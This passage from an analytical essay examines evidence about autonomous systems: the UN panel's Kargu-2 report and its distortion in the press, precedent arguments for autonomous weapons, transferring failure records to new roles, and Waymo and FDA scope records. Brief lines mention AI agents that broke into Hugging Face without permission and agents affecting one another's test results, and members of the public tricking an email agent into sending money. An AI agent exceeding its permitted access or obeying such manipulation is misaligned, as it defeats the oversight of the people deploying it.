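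A single use is also weak evidence of standing permission. Ukrainian intelligence called the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, an autonomous loitering munition, and Just Security writes that it can reportedly find, select and attack targets with no operator involved. If a V2U did choose and destroy a truck by itself, the crew might have had standing permission for such attacks, or permission for a one-day trial, or they might have used a mode their commander had forbidden. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had no permission. A dated order naming the unit would settle whether the V2U crew had permission. Fifty similar strikes would be better evidence than one if commanders knew about them and could have stopped them, because an officer who knowingly lets a practice continue may be permitting it.

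Observers can also generalise from one mode or one stage of a mission. In June 2025, Ukraine used small drones to strike airfields deep inside Russia. Just Security explains that operators selected the final groups of targets on their screens, while the drones could adjust their flight after losing the signal, rank targets and detonate by themselves. Observers might call these drones remotely piloted if they saw only the operators' screens, or autonomous if they studied only the onboard software. An accurate general description would require a list of the modes, the rules on who may select each one, and logs of which mode was on.

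Official silence is harder to interpret. Just Security points out that the Pentagon has never directly stated that it isn't deploying offensive, fully autonomous weapons. How much silence shows depends on how likely the armed force would be to speak if it had used the weapon. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20 per cent estimate that an army has used one, and thinks the army would conceal its use nine times out of ten. If an army that had not used the weapon would also say nothing, the estimate after hearing nothing is

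(0.9 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.18.

The army's silence has barely changed the estimate. But if a law required the army to publish every use, and the army obeyed nine times out of ten, the same silence would cut the estimate to about 2 per cent. Inferring from silence that there was no use therefore requires evidence that the army must report each use and of how often it does so.

### What the UN panel wrote about the Kargu-2

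The Kargu-2 is a small four-rotor drone, made by the Turkish state-owned company STM, that attacks by flying at its target and exploding. It became famous because of two sentences in a 548-page report on Libya by a panel of experts monitoring UN sanctions, including an arms embargo. The panel discussed the drone while explaining how illegally supplied weapons had changed the fighting in the civil war between the UN-recognised Government of National Accord, which Turkey supported, and forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar.

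The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) says that supply convoys and retreating Haftar forces were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by unmanned combat aerial vehicles "or" by "lethal autonomous weapons systems" such as the Kargu-2 and other loitering munitions. The panel wrote that the autonomous weapons were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", which it called "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

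Because of that "or", a reader can't tell which kind of drone hit a particular convoy. The unmanned combat aerial vehicles on the government's side included the remotely piloted Bayraktar TB2. In the next paragraph, however, the panel wrote that both kinds continually harassed retreating units. It evidently believed the government's side had used drones like the Kargu-2, but it didn't describe how operators used them in any particular attack.

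A drone that can attack "without requiring" a data link may still have one, so an operator could have watched the video and approved each strike. The only jamming the panel described in this passage was directed at Haftar's drones, which gives no reason to think the Kargu-2s had lost their links. The word "find" does suggest that the drones could search for targets, but the panel didn't explain what they searched for or what someone had loaded into them before launch.

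Readers also can't check where the claim about programming came from. One footnote covers the whole discussion and lists confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission, two published analyses, the panel's own work and social media commentary. Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*, an article on a French military website, doubts that anyone could establish full autonomy without intercepting the drones' radio signals. This objection is good if the panel relied on videos of the attacks, but weaker if one of the confidential sources had helped to set up the drones. The panel stated that it relied on corroborated evidence, but it didn't publish the corroboration for this claim.

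Press accounts usually date the attack to March 2020. The panel gave no date for the attack but placed these events after the government announced an offensive on 27 March. It listed the Kargu-2 among Turkey's violations of the arms embargo, with 27 May as the date of identification, though the drone could have arrived earlier.

### How a capability became a killing

Journalists noticed the passage in late May 2021, and their small changes in wording turned it into a report of a specific event. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) opens by stating as fact that a drone able to choose its own targets had attacked soldiers, and only then adds "if confirmed". It also quotes the panel with an ellipsis in place of "remotely", the one word in the phrase that might suggest a distant operator.

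The campaign group Stop Killer Robots made a more serious cut. Its *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* replaces the reference to unmanned combat aerial vehicles and the word "or" with an ellipsis, so the sentence attributes the attacks to autonomous weapons alone.

Headlines went further than the panel did. The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time* adds that they may have done so "without being instructed to", although the panel had written that the drones were programmed to attack. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* adds "with no human input". Connecticut Public (2021) used "first battlefield killing" in a headline, although the article acknowledges that the panel did not explicitly say these weapons had killed anyone. The article quotes the researcher Zachary Kallenborn, who had written that if anyone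 was killed in an autonomous attack, it would probably be a historic first.

Some later versions attributed the additions to the panel. Syriac Press' *Turkey likely used lethal autonomous weapons systems in Libya* (2021) credits the panel with the term "killer robots" and with finding that this was the first such use against people, but the panel's passage on the Kargu-2 contains neither. Editorji's *This military drone with AI attacks enemies without operator's command*, a later article about the drone's sales, replaces the convoys and retreating units with one soldier, whom the drone had reportedly attacked without any command.

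Careful writers also misreported what the panel wrote. James Vincent of The Verge warned readers that the panel had not clearly reported any killing by an unsupervised drone. But in the same article, reprinted in Rešlová's teaching case *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, he wrote that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" from the drones. The panel used those words about Pantsir air defence systems. The crews of those systems may have died too, but the panel didn't say so. Five years later, Just Security described the Kargu-2 as engaging forces "without data connectivity". This omits the panel's word "requiring" and so presents a capability of the drone as something it did.

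Unlike some other accounts, Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) notes that the panel had not specified whether anyone was killed.

### The manufacturer's denial and the remaining questions

Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reports that STM denied the drone had attacked targets autonomously in Libya. STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told Nikkei Asia that an operator presses a button and can cancel at any time before the attack, according to EurAsian Times.

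STM's earlier advertising makes the denial less convincing. Bode and Watts (2023) point out on the ICRC's blog that the company now describes missions as fully performed by the operator, but previously advertised "both autonomous and manual modes". STM also claimed that Kargu drones could select targets autonomously in a "fire and forget" mode, according to The Standard's *Robot wars may have started*. If that was true, the drone could do what the company later said it does not do. STM could still be right that operators in Libya approved every strike, but to know that, it would need information from whoever flew the drones.

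The denial and the panel's claim can both be true. The drones may have been able to attack without a link while an operator kept the link open and pressed the button each time. The two accounts conflict if the drones attacked with no link, because an operator couldn't have cancelled the attack. What the button did also matters, because pressing it might approve a particular truck as the target or only start a search.

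UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, judges in *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* that the drones could probably identify moving objects in video. If they only locked onto targets through their cameras, they would have been closer to heat-seeking missiles than to weapons that choose among many kinds of target. UNIDIR is sceptical of both manufacturers' grand claims and users' denials, and adds that an autonomous drone looks the same from the ground as one under human control. Witnesses to the attack could therefore have done little to establish whether the drones were acting autonomously.

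Casualties would be hard to trace to the Kargu-2 even with better witnesses, because government forces also used howitzers and rocket launchers in the same offensive. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies, made this point soon after the story broke. Later discussions by Bode and Watts and by Just Security compare the same claims and denials but don't add a flight log or an order.

| Question | What the published accounts support | Evidence that could settle it |
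|---|---|---|
| Which mode was on? | The panel reported programming that needed no data link; STM says an operator decides | Mission files, control-station logs or recordings of the radio link |
| What did the Kargu-2 attack? | Drones of one kind or another attacked convoys and retreating forces | The drone's video, or fragments matched to a particular strike |
| Did it kill anyone? | The panel's passage attributes no deaths to it | Medical or unit records matched to a Kargu-2 strike |
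| Who permitted the mode? | The passage names nobody | An order from the Libyan or Turkish command |

The question of who permitted an autonomous mode, if anyone did, gets the least attention. Turkish advisers helped the Libyan government's forces plan operations, so that person could have been Libyan or Turkish. Even proof that a Kargu-2 had killed a soldier by itself would not show who gave permission.

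### Thirty countries and the argument from precedent

The Kargu-2 story spread because it seemed to be a first. Other writers argue that armed forces have let defensive weapons choose targets for decades, and that this kind of autonomy must therefore be workable and widely accepted.

*An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) is often cited for its finding that at least 30 countries have defences with supervised autonomous modes. The count covers missile defences such as Aegis and Patriot, guns that protect bases, and devices that protect vehicles by shooting down incoming rockets.

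The paper states in one place that at least 30 countries "have" such systems and in another that they "use" them, but its full list is of countries that "employ or have in development" at least one. The list names exactly 30 countries, so if even one was still developing its only system, fewer than 30 of them had a system to use.

The count also doesn't show how many countries had authorised their crews to use the autonomous modes. The US Army, for example, at first told Patriot crews not to use the system's automatic mode. Scharre and Horowitz recognise the general problem, since they advise readers to examine a weapon's doctrine and procedures as well as its specifications.

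They also describe a much narrower practice than the figure alone suggests. The weapons defended bases and vehicles with people in or on them, and fired only at objects. Supervisors were beside the system, so they could override it even after a software failure. The possible exception was a South Korean sentry gun that targets people, and sources disagreed about whether it could fire without a person's authorisation. A drone that searches for retreating soldiers several kilometres from its operator differs from this practice in its targets, location and probably supervision.

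The count shows that many governments thought automatic defence worth buying or developing. This is fair evidence that they expected it to work, but it doesn't measure how often it fails. Scharre and Horowitz also argue that a definition of "autonomous weapon" is almost certainly wrong if it covers large numbers of weapons already in service, because critics are mainly worried about future weapons. But a government can call an old weapon autonomous and still permit it, as the Pentagon does with Phalanx.

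In international law, a practice becomes binding custom when states generally follow it and accept it as law, and showing acceptance takes different evidence from showing use. A government's silence counts as evidence of acceptance only if it was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. Most governments can't see which mode another navy's guns are in, so their silence about it is weak evidence. Buying a Patriot battery doesn't show that a government considers a particular use of it lawful either. Official statements that a particular use is lawful would be better evidence, including statements from countries that don't own the weapon.

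Hitoshi Nasu, an international lawyer, takes the argument beyond air defence in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021). He observes that many munitions already strike people without human intervention at the last moment, and asks why a selective drone should be less humane than artillery. This is a strong reply to anyone who objects only because no person is involved at the moment of impact. But a drone that searches may decide whom to attack, while a gunner decides where a shell should land, so long experience with artillery doesn't show that anyone has accepted drones choosing whom to attack. Nasu's legal case doesn't depend on precedent, because he argues that commanders can meet their duties by restricting where such drones operate, for example to areas with no civilians. He doubts, though, that the drones could always recognise a wounded soldier.

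The ICRC has used the same history to argue for restrictions. In a 2021 statement that Rešlová reprints, it told governments that armed forces mostly used autonomous weapons against certain military objects, for short periods, away from civilians and under close supervision. It argued that its proposed rules were in line with this practice. If decades of use set a precedent for autonomy, they also set one for these limits. But armed forces may have kept to the limits because their technology was poor, and governments that follow a limit today haven't necessarily agreed to be bound by it.

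Bode, Huelss and Watts are more critical, arguing that the practice of automatic defence has lowered the standard of human control without open debate. On their account, a norm can change without any government announcing a new one. As navies buy faster guns and each upgrade leaves the operator less to do, people come to regard a few seconds to press "stop" as normal human control. The Patriot losses of 2003, which happened after crews had learned to trust the system, support this argument.

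The argument goes too far if every automatic mode counts as evidence that governments have accepted a lower standard. The catalogue of air defence systems doesn't show how often crews use those modes. When a missile arrives in ten seconds, the realistic alternative may have been no defence at all, so it isn't clear that there was a higher standard to lower. Governments have also discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014, so the complaint about a lack of open debate applies more to earlier decades than to the present.

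Amoroso and Tamburrini, who write on the law and ethics of autonomous weapons, neither accept nor reject all of this practice. They would allow milder human control for some defensive uses without extending it to other uses. A government could then let a ship's gun fire automatically at missiles and still require a person to choose every target for a Kargu-2. This answers the claim that anyone who accepts Phalanx must accept whatever comes next. However, their proposal concerns what governments should permit, so it isn't evidence of what they have permitted. It also depends on a narrow definition of "defensive". The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado was acting in self-defence, and a commander could describe an attack on retreating soldiers as defending a city they might return to.

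### Words that match the evidence

Writers can prevent many of these mistakes by choosing the verb that fits their evidence.

| Wording | Evidence it needs | An accurate example |
|---|---|---|
| "can" | A test or demonstration under stated conditions; otherwise the name of whoever makes the claim | STM advertised that the Kargu-2 can select targets by itself |
| "was reported to" | A named source and a date | The UN panel reported in 2021 that drones such as the Kargu-2 were programmed to attack without needing a data link |
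| "was permitted to" | An order or rule that covered the act at the time, and the person or body behind it | The rules for self-defence permitted the Patriot crew to fire at a track like the Tornado's |
| "is generally authorised to" | A standing rule now in force, with the systems, conditions and people it covers | A fleet order in force lets every captain switch the gun to automatic at sea (hypothetical) |

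"Can" may express ability or permission, so a reader could take "the drone can attack without approval" to mean that someone allows it. "Is able to" is safer. "Was reported to" and "was permitted to" let a writer leave out who reported or permitted something. If the writer can't name the person or body that gave permission, "was permitted to" is probably the wrong phrase.

The phrase "is generally authorised to" needs the most evidence because it covers cases nobody has observed. A hundred videos of automatic fire or a list of countries that own the weapon would not justify it without a rule that grants the authority. The 2015 count supports the more modest claim that at least 30 countries had, or were developing, defences that can select and engage targets while a person supervises.

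## What a record in one role shows about another

Even when people know exactly what a system was authorised to do and what it did, they can misjudge how safe it would be in a new role. Suppose a navy has used one model of gun for years and it has never fired at the wrong object. That record is a good reason to trust the gun on similar ships in similar waters. But it is much weaker evidence that the gun would be safe beside a city airport, because almost all of it comes from the open sea, where there was hardly anything to hit by mistake.

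### Splitting a failure rate into conditions

Call each period in automatic mode one use, and count a use as a failure if the gun fires at something it shouldn't. Suppose the gun fails in 0.01 per cent of uses when there is little air traffic and in 1 per cent when there is a lot. At sea, 5 per cent of uses happen in heavy traffic. Beside the airport, 80 per cent do. The overall failure rates are then

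at sea: 0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 1% ≈ 0.06%

at the airport: 0.20 × 0.01% + 0.80 × 1% ≈ 0.80%.

The gun fails about 13 times as often at the airport, although nothing about it has changed. In general, the failure rate in a new role is

F = Σ p(c) × f(c),

where p(c) is how often condition c occurs in the new role, f(c) is the failure rate under that condition, and the sum runs over all the conditions.

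The general can find p(c) by counting aircraft, without switching the gun on. He can't find f(c) that way, so he would like to use the value from the ships. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, study when a result from one setting can be applied in another, which they call the problem of transportability. In their example, researchers run a medical trial in Los Angeles and want to predict the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older. They can take the effect for each age group in Los Angeles and weight it by New York's mix of ages, provided people of the same age respond alike in both cities.

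That condition can fail if the researchers sort people by the wrong characteristic. Suppose they didn't record ages and used language skills instead. A New Yorker may be much older than someone in Los Angeles with the same language test score, and may respond differently to the treatment. The general would make a similar mistake if he sorted the gun's uses by distance from the coast. A ship twenty kilometres from shore may meet few aircraft, but near the airport the same distance could put the gun under the landing route.

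Pearl and Bareinboim show that data on two populations aren't always enough to choose the right method for transferring findings from one to the other, because researchers also need to know how the differences between the populations arise. In their diagrams, they mark every mechanism that might differ between the two. Leaving a mechanism unmarked means assuming that it is the same in both populations, and somebody has to defend that assumption. If researchers mark every mechanism, they can't apply anything learned in one population to the other.

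### What a clean record rules out

The old record often contains no failures, but the failure rate may still be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n independent uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives p ≈ 3/n, an approximate upper bound on the failure rate with 95 per cent confidence. Medical researchers call this the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

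After 3,000 clean uses at sea, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent. Now suppose 10 per cent of cases in the new role fall outside the conditions the navy has observed, and the old bound still holds for the other 90 per cent. Nothing in the record excludes a failure in every unfamiliar case, so the record alone rules out only rates above

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.09%.

The figure reflects the limits of the evidence, and the gun might never fail in the new role. More experience in the old role would hardly help, because even after 3 million uses at sea without a failure, the figure would still be just over 10 per cent.

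The old bound may not hold for the familiar cases either, because it covers the mix of conditions in the record, which may have been mostly easy. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups. If only 300 of the 3,000 uses were at night, the bound for night-time use is 1 per cent, ten times the overall bound.

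The uses must also be independent of one another. If the navy used the system 100 times in almost the same way on each of 30 patrols, it has something closer to 30 pieces of evidence than 3,000. Software agents can even affect one another's results, as they did in the UK institute's test and the Hugging Face incident.

A record with no reported failures is good evidence only if somebody would have noticed and reported a failure. When a drug trial finds no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. If crews report only half of the gun's failures, the upper bound on its failure rate after 3,000 apparently clean uses doubles to 0.2 per cent. Crews may have an incentive to stay quiet about a burst that narrowly missed a friendly jet, particularly if nobody else saw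 it.

How reassuring a bound is depends on what a failure would do. A bound of one failure in 1,000 uses may be fine for a program that sorts email. But a base that switched the gun on ten times a day would use it 3,650 times a year, and the same bound would allow between three and four failures in that time. If each failure could bring down an airliner, the general would want a bound closer to one in a million, and establishing that would take 3 million uses without a failure.

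### When people choose the conditions

A captain who decides when to activate automatic fire affects how often the gun fails, but the calculations so far attribute the record to the gun alone.

A ship near a busy coast might meet heavy traffic 10 per cent of the time. The gun has the same failure rates as before, but an experienced crew recognises 95 per cent of the heavy-traffic periods and keeps the gun in manual mode. Out of every 100 periods, the crew uses automatic mode in all 90 with light traffic and in 0.5 of the 10 with heavy traffic. The failure rate in automatic mode is about 0.015 per cent, so the ship has a better than even chance of completing 3,000 uses without a failure.

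A new captain looks at this record and leaves the gun on automatic all the time. The failure rate rises to

0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.109%,

about seven times higher, and she should expect about three failures in the next 3,000 uses. The old record was accurate, but it measured the gun together with the crew's judgement. It would be good evidence for another ship with an equally careful crew. It would be poor evidence for a proposal to let software decide when to switch the gun on.

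Statisticians call this sampling selection bias. Pearl and Bareinboim distinguish it from differences between populations, because it comes from how people drew the sample. The same bias affects an agent's record if engineers run the agent unattended only on jobs they expect it to handle. Their company would need to know which jobs the engineers kept for themselves before giving the agent every job.

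People can also hide a machine's failures by stepping in just before they happen. Researchers studying automated cars can reduce this bias by counting a crash as automated even if a supervisor took control at the last moment to try to avoid it, but this still leaves out the crashes that supervisors prevented.

### Opponents who adapt

An enemy looks for a machine's weaknesses, while bad weather exposes them only by chance. Suppose the gun's radar confuses two aircraft when their paths cross at a certain angle, and the gun then fails half the time. If this happens by chance in 0.1 per cent of uses, it adds 0.05 percentage points to the gun's failure rate. An enemy who discovers the fault could fly cheap drones across the airliners' route to create those conditions in 40 per cent of uses, and the fault would then add 20 percentage points.

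In the sum, f(c) is unchanged but p(c) has risen sharply for one of the worst conditions. Pearl and Bareinboim's mathematics allows for conditions that respond to the treatment, but the weights must then be the frequencies that apply once the treatment is in use. A count of air traffic taken before the gun arrived would therefore be misleading, and even one taken in the gun's first month could be out of date by the second. The US directive accordingly includes expected countermeasures among the changes that can require a new approval.

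The same problem arises when a company moves a general-purpose agent from internal work to answering the public's emails. During the internal trial, every message came from a colleague. Some members of the public will try to trick the agent into sending them money, and they can keep trying until something works. In the new role, the agent's average failure rate under past conditions matters less than its failure rate under the worst conditions an opponent can create.

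### How far a car would have to drive

Automated driving is a useful comparison because companies have to report crashes and some also publish the distances their cars have driven. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that autonomous vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. That would have taken the fleets of the time tens or even hundreds of years. Paddock said that the most any developer had logged was about 1.3 million miles, according to the engineering website GlobalSpec.

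The rule of three shows why the distances are so long. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, an automated fleet must drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its rate is no higher. If it has one along the way, even one that was entirely another driver's fault, it must drive about 470 million in total.

Testing for more common failures takes much less driving. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Bishop (2016) read one of Kalra and Paddock's graphs as requiring about a million miles for crashes of any kind. A hundred cars could together drive that far in a year. Thomas (2016) replied that this held only if the cars faced the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers. A million miles on quiet, sunny streets wouldn't show that a car was as safe as people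 who also drive on icy roads.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. The company says that this is still too few miles to compare deaths separately, and that none of its cities has appreciable snowfall. Another billion miles in Phoenix would make the comparison of deaths much more precise but would provide no evidence about driving in snow.

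### Comparing like with like

Researchers can reduce the problem by leaving out human driving under conditions the automated cars didn't face. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, does this for Waymo's driverless cars between 2021 and 2024. The cars didn't use freeways during that period, so the paper excludes freeways from the human data and compares crashes in the same urban areas and years. The table shows crashes per million miles, counting only crashes that were, or probably should have been, reported to the police.

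| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin figure rests on two crashes, so it is weak evidence. Los Angeles accounts for about 41 per cent of the miles in the overall human rate, but only 10 per cent of Waymo's miles. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mix of cities gives 3.84 crashes per million miles, which makes Waymo's rate 67 per cent lower than the human rate instead of 68. The difference in the mix of cities therefore explains almost none of the gap.

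Differences within a city can matter much more. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 human injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo uses a benchmark of 6.71. Waymo's allowance for unreported injury crashes raises the rate by a factor of only about 1.5. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from location. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo weights its benchmark towards the parts of the city where its cars drive most, and denser areas tend to have more crashes. The two sources also cover different years. Waymo's rate is about 76 per cent lower than the human rate on the institute's figures and 90 per cent lower on its own, so the choice of comparison clearly affects the size of Waymo's advantage.

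Some mismatches remain between the Waymo and human data. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the institute's study were on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human crashes. The researchers couldn't adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data don't include it. They warn that their results may not apply to Waymo's future locations or to other companies.

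A driverless car also has two roles, carrying passengers and travelling empty between trips. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a preprint covering several companies, Jang (2026) found that the car was empty in 52 per cent of driverless crashes. In Jang's severity comparison, someone was hurt in 28 per cent of driverless crashes and 66 per cent of human-driven ones. The driverless figure was 44 per cent when the car had passengers, so empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap. The injury record of a fleet that is often empty would therefore make one that always carries passengers look safer than it is, although Jang cautions that trips with passengers may also differ in route, time and speed.

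Crash reporting also differs. For most of the period that Teoh and colleagues studied, companies had to report any physical contact, while people fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police. The researchers read 736 reports and judged that 78 per cent described crashes too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police. This screening stops minor crashes from making the automated cars look dangerous, but it relies on descriptions written by the companies. Jang used a language model to classify crashes in a similar way. In 46 per cent of the 512 crashes where the official form named a police agency, the model classified the crash as not needing a report and the company's description didn't mention the police. Incomplete descriptions could therefore make the cars look safer than they are.

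### What justifies going beyond the record

Every deployment requires some extrapolation, so it is fair to object to treating the 10.09 per cent as a reason to refuse permission. Even a ship that stays in the same waters will eventually meet new weather, and a navy that refused to act without an exact precedent could never use a new gun. The figure describes what the record alone establishes, and people who deploy machines usually know more than that. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post to an engineers' mailing list, criticises Kalra and Paddock's approach for considering only the miles a car has driven. Nobody would develop a car without taking many precautions first, and confidence after a period of safe driving depends heavily on the evidence that existed before it.

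One reason to expect a system's record to carry over to a new role is that the same mechanism will do the same work there. The motors that aim the gun should turn just as well beside an airport. The radar is less certain to perform the same way, because hills and buildings reflect its signals, so the general needs a separate argument for each part that matters. Such an argument is harder to make for an AI agent, because its developers often can't identify which features of a task it relied on to succeed. An update can also weaken the argument for any system by changing the mechanism.

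Insurers pricing cover for driverless cars in a new city have to judge how similar it is to cities where the cars have already driven. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, proposes estimating similarity from features such as road layout and pedestrian numbers, and giving more weight to data from cities that resemble the new one. Waymo's record covered 648 crashes and about 116 million miles in four cities, but Jang estimates that it would take about twelve cities to detect whether the new similarity measure improves predictions. A standard set of starting assumptions gave predictions for new cities that ranged over several orders of magnitude, so Jang chose tighter assumptions. The narrower predictions therefore come partly from that choice and partly from the crash data.

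Targeted tests can fill the gaps directly. Suppose the general tests the gun 300 times in the unfamiliar conditions, with real aircraft overhead and no ammunition loaded, and it never selects the wrong target. The bound for those conditions falls from 100 per cent to 1 per cent, and the bound for the new role becomes

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.19%.

We can be at least 90 per cent confident that both parts of the bound hold, instead of 95. Even so, 300 well-chosen tests achieved far more than millions of extra uses at sea could. But the tests have to resemble real conditions. Waymo reports that, in one set of simulated fatal crashes, its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they depend on how realistically the simulation reproduced the crashes.

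The general can also expand the gun's use in stages and watch what happens. Waymo's cars, for example, drove 0.14 million driverless miles in Los Angeles in 2023 and 5 million in 2024. A short first stage is good at exposing frequent failures. If the gun failed in every unfamiliar case, or one use in ten, it would have only about a 4 per cent chance of completing 30 uses without a failure. But if it failed once in 10,000 uses, it would almost certainly complete all 30 without one. So when a single failure could kill 200 people, staging can't replace targeted tests or an understanding of the mechanism. In the first stage, the gun should identify targets but be unable to fire.

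Monitoring has to be quick enough to stop the next stage, and Teoh and colleagues warn that reading crash descriptions one by one will become unsustainable as fleets grow. Monitoring also depends on honest reports. Cruise, a rival of Waymo, stopped its driverless operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and American regulators later announced a settlement over the company's failure to report the crash fully.

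Staging is harder to plan for a general-purpose agent, because nobody can list all the conditions it will meet. The general can estimate that 10 per cent of his cases are unfamiliar. A company that moves its agent from website repairs to "whatever the office needs" may not know whether the share is 1 per cent or 50, so even after 3,000 clean repairs, the bound could be anywhere from about 1 to 50 per cent. The company could make this manageable by adding one kind of task at a time. For example, the agent might draft invoices for a month while a clerk checks each one, and get permission to send them only if the clerk finds very few mistakes. Permission to pay suppliers would need a separate trial, since a good record of drafting invoices doesn't show that the agent can recognise a fraudulent one.

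## Documents that state scope and keep it current

A company that adds tasks to its agent one at a time has to update the scope statement each time, or its staff will soon be relying on an outdated description. Regulators of medical devices and cars already keep such descriptions up to date, and their documents are more complete than most of what AI companies publish about agents. Aviation provides a counterexample, a Boeing 737 MAX function that kept its name while its powers grew.

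### An eye test with one camera

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed the sale of IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Clinic staff photograph the patient's eyes and send the pictures to its maker's server. The software decides whether the patient has more than a mild form of the disease, without an eye specialist reading the pictures first.

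The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, contains most of what a scope statement needs.

| Field | Entry for IDx-DR |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether the patient has more than mild diabetic retinopathy |
| Patients | Adults with diabetes whom nobody has previously diagnosed with retinopathy |
| Input | Two colour photographs of each eye, taken with a Topcon NW400 camera |
| Output | Disease detected, disease not detected, or images not good enough |
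| Human role | Trained staff take the photographs, and a physician reviews the result and advises the patient |
| Excluded uses | Looking for glaucoma or any other disease, or finding out whether somebody has diabetes |

The FDA allowed the company to market the system for this use. Each clinic still decides which of its staff may use it, so the summary can't show who authorised a particular test. The summary also has no expiry date and no limit on the number of patients.

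The evidence came from a study of 900 people at ten primary care sites. The researchers could fully analyse the results of 819. The software detected the disease in 173 of the 198 people who had it (87.4 per cent) and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 who didn't (89.5 per cent). The targets, set in advance, were 85 and 82.5 per cent.

The summary discloses that these figures leave out 35 participants with no completed reading from the specialists who provided the correct answers. If all 35 had the disease, the detection rate would have been 80.7 per cent, below the target. The summary attributes 33 of the 73 unusable results to the software in one place and 38 in another.

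Clinics need to know which patients the study covered because the meaning of a result depends on them. Of the 238 people whom the software flagged, 73 per cent had the disease. The researchers had deliberately recruited people with poorly controlled diabetes for part of the study, to find more serious cases. At a clinic where only 10 per cent of patients had the disease, the same accuracy would make about 48 per cent of the positive results correct:

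(0.1 × 0.874) ÷ (0.1 × 0.874 + 0.9 × 0.105) ≈ 0.48.

The restriction to one camera has a similar basis, because the software analysed only NW400 pictures in the study. The FDA's *Indications for Use* for EyeArt, a rival system, names two Canon cameras as well as the NW400, and covers a more severe stage of the disease. The statement "the FDA has approved AI eye screening" omits all these differences.

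### What changed after 2018

The FDA also required the company to have a protocol specifying which technical changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Such a change needs a new submission before the company can sell the altered version. The company therefore had to decide what counted as significant before it had a particular update to defend.

The first of two later clearances, in June 2021, covered a new version that gave staff on-screen guidance for taking the photographs and alerted them during the test if a picture was poor. According to Innolitics, the patients, the condition and the camera stayed the same. The company provided software tests and a study in which untrained operators used the new screens, but no new clinical data.

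In June 2022, the FDA cleared a version of IDx-DR with a new component for judging image quality. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* reports that the company ran it on the pictures of 850 participants from the original study. The detection rate rose from 87.4 to 87.7 per cent, and the share of healthy people correctly identified rose from 89.5 to 90.1 per cent. But the share of people who got any result fell from 96.4 to 95.2 per cent, about ten fewer people. The new version may look slightly more accurate partly because it rejected some difficult pictures. Testing both versions on the same people allowed a direct comparison but provided no evidence about other kinds of patient.

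Neither clearance widened the permission. A reader could easily assume otherwise, because "the FDA cleared a new version" sounds like an expansion.

The product's name has also changed. *Indications for Use*, from Digital Diagnostics, which now makes the system, calls it LumineticsCore, so a clinic that searched only under that name might miss the 2018 summary. The page also excludes pregnant patients and anyone who reports blurred vision or other visual symptoms. A clinic would miss these exclusions if it copied only the one-sentence description of the permitted use.

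### A speed limit that rose by amendment

UN Regulation No. 157 sets the conditions for approving vehicles with automated lane keeping. Such a vehicle steers and controls its own speed on a highway, and the driver must take over when prompted. The regulation took effect on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. Governments have since widened it in steps, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* lists each step with its date.

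| In force from | What the regulation covered |
|---|---|
| 22 January 2021 | Lane keeping on highways at up to 60 km/h |
| 22 June 2022 | Goods vehicles as well |
| 4 January 2023 | Speeds of up to 130 km/h, and lane changes |

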